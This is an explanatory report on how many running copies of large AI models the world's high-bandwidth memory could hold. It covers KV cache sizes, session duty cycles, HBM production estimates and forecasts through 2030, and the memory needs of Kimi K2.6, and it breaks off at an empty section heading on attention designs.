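# How many AI models the world's high-bandwidth memory could hold at once

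## What it takes to keep an AI model in memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking memory chips and packaging the stack beside a processor. The processors that run large AI models in data centres rely on it, and a model produces text at a useful speed only while its data is in HBM. The world's supply of HBM therefore limits how many AI models can run at the same time. That limit depends on how many bytes a running model occupies and on what counts as a copy of a model.

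### Weights, tokens and the KV cache

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of text well, and after that they stay fixed. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes half a byte per weight when it estimates the world's capacity to run such models. At that precision, Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 GB.

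The model works on text in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The processor turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through dozens of layers, multiplying by the weights in each. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs.

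In most layers, the calculation for the newest token also uses the tokens before it, through an operation called attention. The processor computes two lists of numbers for each token in each of these layers, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each earlier token counts towards the newest one, and the values carry the information passed to it. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, servers save them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Each stretch of text has its own cache, which Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call a "private notebook" in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*. The cache gains one entry per token, and in a standard design the processor rereads all of it at every step.

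A session here is one running instance of a model, with its own text and its own KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the context length, which is the number of tokens the session keeps available to the model. How fast it grows depends heavily on the model's design. By Epoch AI's figures, a 5 GB cache covers about 140,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6, while the Llama 3.1 70B design used as an example in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) would fill 5 GB with about 15,000 tokens.

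A model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, the processor works through the whole input in parallel and builds the KV cache. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, reading the cache and adding an entry to it at each step.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 of these experts. This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of the weights have to stay loaded.

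### Why the active data sits in HBM

Each decode step reads the weights and cached keys and values from memory into the processor, so memory speed matters as much as capacity. HBM is fast because each stack sits very close to the processor and connects to it through an unusually wide interface. JEDEC, the memory standards body, specifies 2,048 data lines, up to 2 TB per second of bandwidth and up to 64 GB of storage for each stack of HBM4, the newest generation.

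In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) compare the capacity and bandwidth of typical parts. A 48 GB stack of HBM4 delivers 1,638 GB per second. A 64 GB module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, delivers 51 GB per second. A flash storage card holds 4,096 GB but delivers only 4 GB per second.

Those figures make the case for HBM once one applies them to 500 GB of weights. Eleven HBM4 stacks would hold the weights, and together they could deliver all of them to the processors in about 28 thousandths of a second. Eight DDR5 modules would also hold them, but one full read would take 1.2 seconds. From the flash card it would take about two minutes. If each step reads all the weights, as Epoch AI assumes for decode, those are the shortest possible times between one token and the next. (A mixture of experts serving a single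 session reads less than this, though a server that handles many sessions together uses most of the experts at every step.)

HBM is fast but expensive. Ma and Patterson find that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the cost per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the costs of HBM and DDR4 to keep diverging in the long run, so operators have good reason to reserve HBM for data in use.

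### Two meanings of "copy"

"A million copies of an AI model" can mean a million weight replicas or a million sessions, and the memory required differs enormously between the two. A weight replica is a full set of the model's weights loaded in memory. A session can share a replica with many other sessions.

Many sessions can share one copy of the weights because running the model does not change them. Servers group sessions into a batch, and at each step they read the weights from HBM once and apply them to every session in the batch. Ho and colleagues compare this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. Each session needs its own KV cache, however, because its keys and values depend on its own text.

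Take round numbers close to Kimi K2.6 with a fairly long context: 500 GB of weights and 5 GB of cache per session. With *N* sessions on one replica, the memory needed is

500 GB + *N* × 5 GB.

At 10 GB each, 100 sessions take 1 TB. Giving each session its own 505 GB replica of the model would take about 50 TB.

| Sessions | HBM needed, all on one replica | HBM needed, one replica each | HBM per session when sharing |
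|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 GB | 505 GB | 505 GB |
| 10 | 550 GB | 5 TB | 55 GB |
| 100 | 1 TB | 50 TB | 10 GB |
| 1,000 | 5.5 TB | 505 TB | 5.5 GB |

As a replica serves more sessions, its weights take up less memory per session, and the cache eventually takes up most of the total. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which links 72 processors so that they can serve one large model together, has 13.4 TB of HBM. It could hold 26 replicas of this model and no sessions, or one replica and about 2,580 sessions. Dividing the world's HBM by the size of a model's weights gives the number of replicas, and with these figures the number of sessions is about a hundred times higher.

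Sessions can also share a little of their caches. When several begin with identical text, such as the same instructions from a company that has built a product on the model, the server can keep one set of keys and values for that opening. If 1 GB of each 5 GB cache came from a common opening, the 100 sessions would need 901 GB instead of 1,000. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, a change anywhere in the opening prevents reuse of everything after it, and cached states are stored on individual machines, so sessions on different machines can't share them.

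### Resident, suspended and generating sessions

A session produces text only part of the time. A chat pauses until the person replies. An AI agent, a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a search engine, pauses while each tool runs. During a pause, the KV cache takes up as much HBM as before unless the server moves it.

A session is *resident* while its KV cache is in HBM alongside a loaded copy of the model's weights, so it can continue at once. A resident session is *actively generating* when the processor is producing tokens for it, and *idle* when it is waiting for a tool or a person. A session is *suspended* when the server has moved its cache to slower memory or storage and must load it back before the session can continue. Operators can also delete the cache and keep only the text, which takes up very little space, but the processor must then repeat the prefill when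 the session resumes.

Suspension is routine. vLLM (2026), a widely used program for serving models, moves the cache first to the server's ordinary memory and from there to files, remote storage or other machines, and brings it back by the same route. According to Microsoft's *prompt caching* page, its cloud service moves keys and values to storage local to the processor when memory is full, and keeps them for up to 24 hours. Bringing back a 5 GB cache takes only a tenth of a second over a link that carries 50 GB per second, or one second from a drive that reads 5 GB per second.

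*TripleKV* (2026) compares three ways for a server to handle an agent's cache while the agent uses a tool and another agent needs the same processor. If the server evicts the cache and reloads it on demand, both agents wait for storage, and the memory reserved for loading delays the agents queued behind them. If the server reloads the cache before the first agent's expected return, that agent starts on time, but the memory set aside for it blocks the other agent. If the server keeps the cache in HBM, the cache takes up memory for the whole tool call.

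The pauses take up most of a session's lifetime. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed records from Microsoft's office software, including 17 million model calls made by a research agent over eight days. They calculated that if servers held the cache of every live session in HBM, the model would be running for only 5.6% of the time the cache was there, a share engineers call the duty cycle. About six of every 100 sessions held in memory would then be generating at a given moment. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also finds that production sessions are idle for most of their lifetime.

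The 5.6% figure is specific to one company's product and to a policy of never releasing a cache, which a server short of memory would not follow. When Arya and colleagues replayed the records with a rule that released any cache left idle for an hour, the peak memory needed fell by a factor of 3.6, while the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%. A server that suspends sessions quickly keeps fewer of them in memory, and a larger share of those are busy.

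Which endpoint holds the data in memory also matters. In the same records, the second of two consecutive calls to a model reused 89% of its context on average when both calls went to the same serving endpoint, and 29% when the second went to a different endpoint in the region.

Suspended sessions use no HBM, so the HBM ceiling applies only to resident sessions. The number of suspended sessions depends on the supply of ordinary memory and storage, and could be far larger than the number of resident ones.

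### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic

Three resources can run out as the number of sessions grows. *Capacity* is the number of bytes HBM can hold. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes that can move between HBM and the processor each second. *Arithmetic throughput* is the number of multiplications and additions the processor can do each second. According to Epoch AI, the GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of capacity, 576 TB per second of memory bandwidth, and an arithmetic throughput of 720 million billion operations per second at 4-bit precision.

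Capacity settles whether a session can be resident. Bandwidth and arithmetic settle how fast it runs. Since a processor can calculate and move data at the same time, Epoch AI takes the duration of each stage of the work to be whichever is longer:

time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic throughput, bytes moved ÷ bandwidth).

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because the processor applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once and so does many calculations for each byte it fetches. Memory bandwidth tends to limit decode, because the processor reads a session's entire cache to produce each token, and no other session can use that data. Li and colleagues work through an extreme case in which a 70-billion-weight model receives 128,000 tokens and writes 32,000. The cache occupies about 40 GB when writing starts, and the processor reads about 1.5 million GB from it over the whole answer.

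The GB200 rack shows how memory capacity and bandwidth interact. Filled with one replica and 2,580 sessions, it would need about 23 milliseconds to read its 13.4 TB once, even at the full speed on its specification sheet. If all the sessions were generating at one token per step, none could get more than about 43 tokens per second. Some newer designs read only selected parts of the cache, which raises this limit. But hardware trends have made bandwidth more of a bottleneck. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

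The capacity ceiling is the number of copies that fit in the world's HBM, which depends on the amount of HBM and the bytes needed for each replica and each session. The throughput ceiling is the number of sessions that bandwidth and computing power can keep working at a stated speed. If the throughput ceiling is lower, it sets the limit, and more memory would add only idle sessions.

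## Industry figures: how much high-bandwidth memory is made, and forecasts to 2030

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. They do not consistently report HBM sales separately, so analysts estimate total production from revenue, market shares, shipment plans and factory capacity. Their figures suggest production of roughly 1.4 EB in 2024, 2.5 EB in 2025, 4 EB in 2026 and 6 to 7 EB in 2027. Forecasts beyond 2027 vary widely because they depend on unfinished factories and on how long companies keep raising their spending on AI.

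### From dollars to bytes

The AI Chip Components dataset from Epoch AI puts the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Both figures come from Micron's public statements. Goldman Sachs put the 2025 market at $36 billion.

To trace sales within each year, Epoch AI takes one supplier's HBM revenue and scales it up by that supplier's share of the market:

global HBM market = company's HBM revenue ÷ company's market share.

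The revenue figures come from company disclosures. SK Hynix told investors that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. (DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the family of chips that includes HBM and the ordinary memory in phones, PCs and servers.) Micron disclosed more than $1 billion of HBM revenue in one quarter early in 2025, and nearly $2 billion two quarters later. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm. Dividing a supplier's revenue by its share gives the size of the market, so $2 billion of sales and a 21% share, for example, imply a total of about $9.5 billion.

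The resulting series rises from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, with a dip in early 2025, when shipments reportedly shrank. Epoch AI is more confident in the annual totals than in any single quarter, since Counterpoint's shares may be wrong. But the annual totals are also uncertain, because they rest mainly on one supplier's estimate of the whole market.

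Samsung's HBM3E, the generation in the leading AI chips of 2025, sells for roughly $1.50 per gigabit according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, or about $12 per gigabyte. At that price, the market's dollar value equals 1.5 EB of memory in 2024 and 2.9 EB in 2025.

However, $12 is one company's price, reported in October 2026, and bit shipments suggest that buyers paid somewhat more on average. The analysis firm TechInsights put 2024 shipments at 11 billion gigabits, or 1.4 EB, according to ZDNet Korea's *메모리 시장 내년까지 HBM 호황 후 3년 조정기 진입*. Dividing Epoch AI's market total by that figure gives $13 per gigabyte. For 2025, ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다* gives about 4 billion gigabits for Samsung and 12 billion for SK Hynix, together 2 EB. Micron's disclosed revenue was 15% to 21% of Epoch AI's market estimate in the matching quarters. If Micron also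 shipped a fifth of the bits, the 2025 total was 2.5 EB and the average price was $14 per gigabyte.

### Shipment plans and a wrong unit

Some published plans for 2026 and 2027 look far larger than this. Megaobzor, a Russian technology site, cites a Business Times report forecasting that Samsung will ship 12 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027. It gives 18 billion and 24 billion for SK Hynix.

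The unit must be gigabits. If it were gigabytes, the two companies would ship 30 EB of HBM in 2026. The entire DRAM industry can make only about 40 EB that year, according to a Commercial Times estimate in *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks the memory market. HBM accounts for only about 9% of DRAM bits, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). At $12 per gigabyte, 30 EB would also cost $360 billion, about ten times the whole 2025 HBM market.

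Korean reports give nearly the same numbers in gigabits. ZDNet Korea expects Samsung to ship about 11 billion gigabits in 2026 and SK Hynix about 20 billion. The brokerage KB Securities forecast 11.2 billion for Samsung, according to *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026). If the plans in Megaobzor are in gigabits, they come to 3.75 EB for the two companies in 2026 and 5.5 EB in 2027.

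Those totals exclude Micron. The Swiss bank UBS expects it to ship 20% of all HBM bits in 2027, against 41% for Samsung and 39% for SK Hynix, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*. If Micron's share is also 20% in 2026, the three companies together would ship 4.7 EB in 2026 and 6.9 EB in 2027. UBS's shares add up to 100%, so any HBM from Chinese manufacturers would be additional.

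Other estimates fall on both sides of these figures. UBS puts HBM demand at 33.1 billion gigabits in 2026 and 58.7 billion in 2027, as 陳 reports in *HBM需求爆發！瑞銀：全球記憶體晶片6月銷售額746億美元創史高*. TrendForce's 9% bit share for HBM in 2026 implies 3.6 EB out of 40 EB of DRAM. Its 13% share for 2027 implies 6.2 EB if DRAM supply grows by 19.3% that year, as UBS expects.

| Estimate of HBM output, in EB | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
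|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's dollar totals at $12 per GB | 1.5 | 2.9 | – | – |
| TechInsights' shipment count | 1.4 | – | – | – |
| Makers' shipments or plans, with Micron at 20% | – | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| UBS's demand forecast | – | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| HBM's share of all DRAM bits | – | – | 3.6 | 6.2 |

(The UBS figure for 2025 follows from its statement that demand would grow by 90% in 2026.)

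The estimates for 2026 differ by about 30%, largely because they differ on SK Hynix's output. UBS gives the company 48% of the market, or 16 billion gigabits based on UBS's own total, which is below the 18 to 20 billion in the reported plans. TrendForce's older forecasts are near the lower end of the range. TrendForce (2025) expected shipments to pass 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 EB, in 2026, and TrendForce (2025) later forecast a 70% rise in HBM consumption that year.

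An estimate based on demand is lower still. Commercial Times estimated 750 petabytes (0.75 EB) of memory for live AI services at Google, Amazon and OpenAI in 2026 and doubled it for spare capacity. It added 800 petabytes for Meta, Apple and the Chinese market and 500 for training new models, for a total of about 3 EB of high-speed memory. The makers' shipments are a better guide, because the doubling is a rule of thumb and the list leaves out several large buyers.

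TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM bits will grow 50 to 60% in 2027. This is close to the 47% in the makers' plans and well below the 77% in UBS's forecast. Growth of 50 to 60% from 4.1 EB would give 6.2 to 6.6 EB.

### How a wafer becomes HBM

Memory makers print hundreds of identical chips, called dies, on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. For ordinary DRAM, they cut the dies apart, test them and mount them side by side on a circuit board. For HBM, they also etch vertical connections through each die, grind the dies thin, stack 8 or 12 of them on a base die that communicates with the processor, and bond the layers together.

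This process gets fewer bytes out of each wafer because the vertical connections and the wide interface take up area that could have held memory cells. Stacking adds losses that compound with each layer. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of the stacks work, and one bad layer can waste the good ones in the same stack.

A stack can store data correctly but still be too slow. ZDNet Korea reports that SK Hynix struggled to get its HBM4 to top speed in tests, mainly because too little power reached the uppermost dies, and that the company revised some of the circuits. Nvidia had asked for up to 11.7 gigabits per second on each data line, well above the 8 in the JEDEC standard, though it also buys slower parts to build enough processors.

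Packaging the stacks beside the processor causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of the packages made on mature production lines work, and the HBM in a failed package is lost. Finished processors therefore contain a few per cent less HBM than the memory makers ship.

Comparing HBM's share of wafers with its share of bits shows the total silicon it uses per bit, relative to other DRAM. TrendForce publishes both shares for the three big makers. The ratio in the last column below is HBM's wafer share per bit divided by that of all other DRAM.

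| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

Other estimates are similar or higher. Commercial Times gives a factor of four, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts the manufacturing cost of HBM at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM. TrendForce's percentages are rounded, and a small change in the 9% would raise the 2026 ratio above three. A factor of about three therefore fits the evidence, with four as an upper estimate.

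The factor may not improve much. Samsung's memory sales chief, Jaejune Kim, said that the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and more metal layers, and that shifting production from ordinary DRAM to HBM will then physically limit supply (CNews, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026).

A company's wafer capacity is also an imperfect guide to its output. Lee reports that Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity from 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while UBS estimates SK Hynix's capacity at 230,000. Yet SK Hynix's planned shipments for 2026 are at least 50% larger than Samsung's. Samsung was still building up production for much of the year, and a company can have wafers in process long before it has qualified stacks to sell.

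### Why the ceiling is economic

The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, so a maker can produce more HBM by producing less ordinary DRAM. On TrendForce's figures, 22% of DRAM wafers yield about 3.6 EB of HBM in 2026, so all of them would yield about 16 EB. Using Commercial Times' factor of four gives about 13 EB. Either figure is three to four times the likely output, but reaching it would leave no memory for phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

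Makers divide production between HBM and ordinary DRAM by comparing what a wafer of each earns. HBM prices are mostly fixed in annual contracts, while ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply from the second half of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 server memory brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce, which expects suppliers to move production between the two depending on how HBM price negotiations turn out. TechInsights found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM despite its much higher cost.

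TrendForce expects the price of HBM4 to rise from $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027 ($24 to $44 per gigabyte), according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌*. It also expects HBM's share of wafers to grow from 23% to nearly 30%. The Tribune reports that TrendForce expects the average price of all HBM to rise 121% in 2027. Samsung has reportedly asked for between $4.50 and $5 per gigabit, though final contract prices are not public.

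These price increases make dollar forecasts a poor guide to how many bytes will be made. In December 2025, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, forecast a $100 billion HBM market in 2028 (Lee, 2025, *Samsung, SK hynix profit to reach $68 billion each on AI supercycle*). At $12 to $14 per gigabyte, roughly the prices of the time, $100 billion would buy 7 to 8 EB. At the prices expected for HBM4 in 2027, it would buy 2.3 to 4.2 EB, no more than the industry made in 2026. Mehrotra's forecast is therefore useful for estimating bytes only if it is converted at December 2025 prices.

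Several things slow the movement of wafers. HBM needs its own stacking and testing equipment, and customers have to approve each product before they buy it. Contracts also commit capacity in advance. CNews reports that Samsung's long-term agreements with ten large customers, including makers of phones, car electronics and network equipment, cover 60 to 70% of its capacity. In early 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that Samsung was unlikely to be able to ship more HBM that year than planned, because most of its newest DRAM capacity was already assigned to HBM. Output is therefore close to fixed within a year, but prices influence it much more over two or three years.

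Some forecasts of that movement are too high. Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* reports an executive's estimate that the supply of ordinary DRAM could fall by about 70% in 2027. If all the freed wafers went to HBM, HBM output would more than triple in a year. A drop that large looks very unlikely, because the same article also forecasts that non-HBM DRAM will grow by about 15% annually, and TrendForce's wafer shares for 2027 leave 70% of production to ordinary DRAM.

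Scarcity also changes how chip designers use the HBM they get. Nvidia's original design for Rubin Ultra, a processor planned for 2027, used 12-layer stacks of HBM4E. TrendForce reports that since the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia has also considered 8-layer stacks and the older HBM4. Stacks with fewer layers would let the same number of memory dies supply more processors, each with less memory, without changing the world's total HBM capacity.

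### New factories

Makers can also increase output with new factories, or fabs, but these take years to build and equip. Several makers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but construction and equipment schedules will delay any real increase until the second half of that year and substantial output until 2028, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

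The main projects, from Lee, The Korea Herald and 莊, in *記憶體仍迎牛市！瑞銀大幅上修DRAM價格預測、供需失衡恐延續至2028年*, are these:

| Maker | Site | Timing and size |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X in Cheongju, South Korea | Production schedule brought forward |
| SK Hynix | First fab in Yongin, South Korea | Clean room due online in early 2027 |
| Samsung | P5 in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Operation due in 2028; 60 trillion won ($41.5 billion) |
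| Micron | Expansion in Hiroshima, Japan | HBM and other advanced chips, shipping from about summer 2028; 1.5 trillion yen ($9.3 billion) |
| Micron | Two fabs in Boise, Idaho, and a site near Syracuse, New York | Groundbreaking in New York in January 2026 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Two fabs each in south-west Korea | 800 trillion won ($522 billion) in total |

UBS expects SK Hynix's HBM capacity to grow 17%, from 230,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 270,000 at the end of 2027, but the company plans to increase shipments by a third over the same period. To do that, it would have to get more gigabits from each wafer or benefit in 2027 from capacity it added late in 2026.

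An analyst at Citrini, a research firm, has added up the expansion plans of the whole DRAM industry. Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* reports the total as about 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026 and up to 4.8 million by the end of 2030, including the Chinese maker CXMT. That would be growth of about 24% a year. It is a theoretical maximum, before manufacturing losses and before makers decide which products to make. SK Hynix expects to double its supply by 2030 at most, although its customers are asking for five times the present amount.

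### Shortage or glut

The makers expect demand to exceed supply for years. SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026). The company's long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. CNews reports that Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue through 2028, and that it has already sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027.

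Independent forecasters mostly agree about 2027. According to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of that year. The article adds that makers need to raise annual output by about 12% to close the gap, while Counterpoint projects 7.5%. These percentages can't refer to HBM, because HBM output is growing by half or more each year and a 12% rise would not close a 40% gap. They make more sense as growth rates for total memory production.

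Forecasters disagree about 2028. UBS expects the shortage to last until mid-2028, followed by a mild downturn in 2029, as 김 (2026) reports in *반도체 ‘죽음의 사이클’ 없다*. TrendForce expects memory prices to level off in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Morales (2026) in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. TrendForce's forecast covers memory in general, and HBM prices could behave differently.

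Investors worry more about a glut than memory makers do. By July 2026, a rally in memory shares had stalled as investors asked whether record spending on data centres would end in oversupply (Wang 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also identifies future overcapacity as a risk. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between their mid-year peak and late October on fears that AI spending would slow, Ganglani reports.

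The argument for a glut is that memory makers have tended to expand together when prices are high, and their new fabs open together several years later, whether or not demand is still growing. The argument for a long shortage is that this time makers have signed multi-year contracts before building, and they design HBM around particular customers' chips, so they are less likely to flood the market with unsold stock. UBS cites the contracts and the customer-specific designs as reasons to expect a soft landing.

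Either outcome depends on how much cloud companies spend on AI. 陳 quotes UBS's warning that demand, not supply, is what no one can fully model. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. It also says that more expensive memory will take a growing share of their budgets. Contracts give memory makers some protection, but buyers in serious trouble may try to renegotiate or delay deliveries.

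SK Hynix also benefits if customers expect a shortage until 2030, because they then have a strong reason to sign long contracts at high prices. Its forecast is still useful evidence about supply, because the company knows its own construction schedule, but weaker evidence about demand in 2030.

The independent forecasts have a poor record too. In September 2025, ZDNet Korea reported that TechInsights expected memory revenue of $170 billion in 2026 and a 25% fall in prices in 2028. DRAM revenue alone reached $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint figure given by 김. Because TechInsights underestimated the boom so badly, its forecast is weak evidence of when the boom will end.

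The forecasts differ partly because some use "demand" to mean what buyers are likely to receive, and others what buyers would take if they could get it. For 2026, UBS calculates a memory shortfall of 8.1%, while TrendForce calculates 1 to 2%. For 2027, UBS forecasts HBM demand of 7.3 EB, only slightly above the 6.9 EB in the makers' plans, yet other analysts believe that supply will cover just 60% of demand.

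The effect of a glut on the number of bytes made depends on its cause. If prices fall because makers have built too much, HBM output will be high. If they fall because AI companies have cut their orders, makers will postpone fabs and return wafers to ordinary DRAM, and output will be lower than planned. Output could grow quickly or slowly during a long shortage, since a shortage only means that demand is growing faster.

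### Three paths to 2030

The low, middle and high paths below are extrapolations from the figures above, and no company or analyst has published them. All three start from 1.4 EB in 2024 and 2.5 EB in 2025.

| Output in EB (growth on the year before) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.8 (+50%) | 4.1 (+65%) | 4.7 (+88%) |
| 2027 | 5.6 (+50%) | 6.4 (+55%) | 7.5 (+60%) |
| 2028 | 6.2 (+10%) | 7.9 (+23%) | 10.2 (+36%) |
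| 2029 | 6.8 (+10%) | 9.7 (+23%) | 13.9 (+36%) |
| 2030 | 7.5 (+10%) | 11.9 (+23%) | 18.9 (+36%) |

For 2026, the low path uses TrendForce's forecast of just over 30 billion gigabits, the middle path uses UBS's 33.1 billion, and the high path uses the makers' plans with Micron added. For 2027, the three paths use the bottom, centre and top of TrendForce's 50 to 60% range. The high figure for 2027, 7.5 EB, is slightly above UBS's demand forecast.

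In the low path, AI spending disappoints from 2028 and HBM output stops growing faster than that of other memory. HBM output then grows 10% a year, the low end of the 10 to 15% that Commercial Times gives for annual growth in DRAM capacity. Output could fall below this path in a severe slump, because makers can idle wafer capacity as well as switch it to other memory.

In the middle path, HBM output grows 23% a year, the midpoint of 19% and 27%. The lower rate assumes that total HBM output grows in line with SK Hynix's statement that it can at most double its supply by 2030, which works out to about 19% a year. The wafer figures in Digital Citizen and Megaobzor give almost the same rate. Total capacity grows by about 12% a year and around half of the new capacity goes to HBM, so from a starting share of 30%, the number of HBM wafers grows by 19 to 20% a year. The higher rate is the growth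 needed to get from 6.4 EB in 2027 to TechInsights' 2030 forecast of 105 billion gigabits, or 13.1 EB. (TechInsights' stated growth rate of 57% a year fits a five-year span, but its dates, 2024 to 2030, are six years apart and give 46%.)

At late-2025 prices, Mehrotra's market forecast corresponds to 7 to 8 EB in 2028. This is a rough check on the middle path, which gives 7.9 EB for that year.

The high path assumes that the makers build everything in the Citrini tally. DRAM capacity would then reach about 2.5 million wafers a month at the end of 2027, with 30% of it, or 750,000 wafers, making HBM. If half of the capacity added from then to the end of 2030 went to HBM, HBM capacity would grow 36% a year to about 1.9 million wafers a month, or 40% of the industry's total. This estimate is generous, because a fab that opens late in 2030 adds little to that year's output.

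All three paths assume that HBM will keep needing about three times as many wafers per byte as other DRAM and that the number of bytes per wafer will stay steady. Finer manufacturing processes would raise output above these paths, and the larger dies that Samsung expects in HBM4E and HBM5 would lower it. The gap between the low and high paths is 34% in 2027 and grows to a factor of 2.5 by 2030.

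## Published model designs: how many bytes one copy needs

The number of AI models that fit in the world's exabytes of HBM depends on the size of one copy of a model's weights and the size of each session's cache. Companies such as Moonshot AI release their models' weights with a settings file that gives the layer dimensions, which are enough to calculate both sizes.

The size of a replica is

weight bytes = number of weights × bytes per weight.

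Developers commonly store a finished model at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to serve it. Engineers call this rounding quantisation. A session's cache takes up

cache bytes = layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number × context length.

The first three terms multiply to give the bytes per token, which is the easiest way to compare designs.

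Measurements on running servers agree closely with the second formula. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a 36-layer model running on vLLM used 143.98 KiB per cached token, against a calculated 144.00. Across 40 requests, memory use stayed within about 1% of the prediction. Older servers wasted far more memory because they reserved a large space for each session in advance. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, cites a finding that this left 60 to 80% of cache memory unused, while servers that allocate memory in small blocks waste less than 4%.

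### Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's figure of 500 GB for Kimi K2.6 is the 1 trillion weights listed on Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, at 4 bits each. But the 4-bit version that people download takes up about 594 GB on disk and needs about 640 GB of processor memory, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. vLLM's guide, *Kimi K2.6*, also gives 640 GB.

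Most of the difference can be explained by the settings file for the previous version, Kimi K2.5, on Hugging Face, a site where companies publish models. Epoch AI finds that the two versions appear to share a design. Only the model's experts are stored at 4 bits. Each of the 60 layers that contain experts has 384 of them, with 44 million weights each, for a total of 1.015 trillion weights, or 507 GB. The 4-bit format rounds the weights in groups of 32, and each group needs a scaling factor to convert the rounded numbers back to their original range. If each factor takes 16 bits, the factors add 63 GB. The remaining weights, including those used for attention, stay at 16 bits and add about 24 GB.

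These come to about 595 GB, almost exactly the size on disk. The other 45 GB or so is probably working space for the calculations. An NVL72 rack could hold 20 copies of the model at 640 GB each, compared with 26 at the nominal 500 GB.

According to the settings file, the cache stores 576 numbers per token in each of the model's 61 layers. At one byte per number, that is 35,136 bytes, or about 35 KB, per token. The cache therefore needs 0.28 GB for a session with 8,000 tokens of context, 4.5 GB for 128,000 tokens, and 9.2 GB for the model's maximum of 262,144 tokens.

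Storing each number in one byte is the server operator's choice. The settings file does not specify a reduced-precision cache, and at 16 bits per number the cache would double to 70 KB per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the same 70 KB for a model of DeepSeek-V3's type, which has the same number of layers and the same 576 numbers per layer. Caches with 8-bit numbers are common. vLLM's recipe for Nvidia's B300 processors uses one, and the *Kimi K2.6* guide for SGLang, another serving program, sets one by default on AMD processors.

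### Attention designs and the size of the cache

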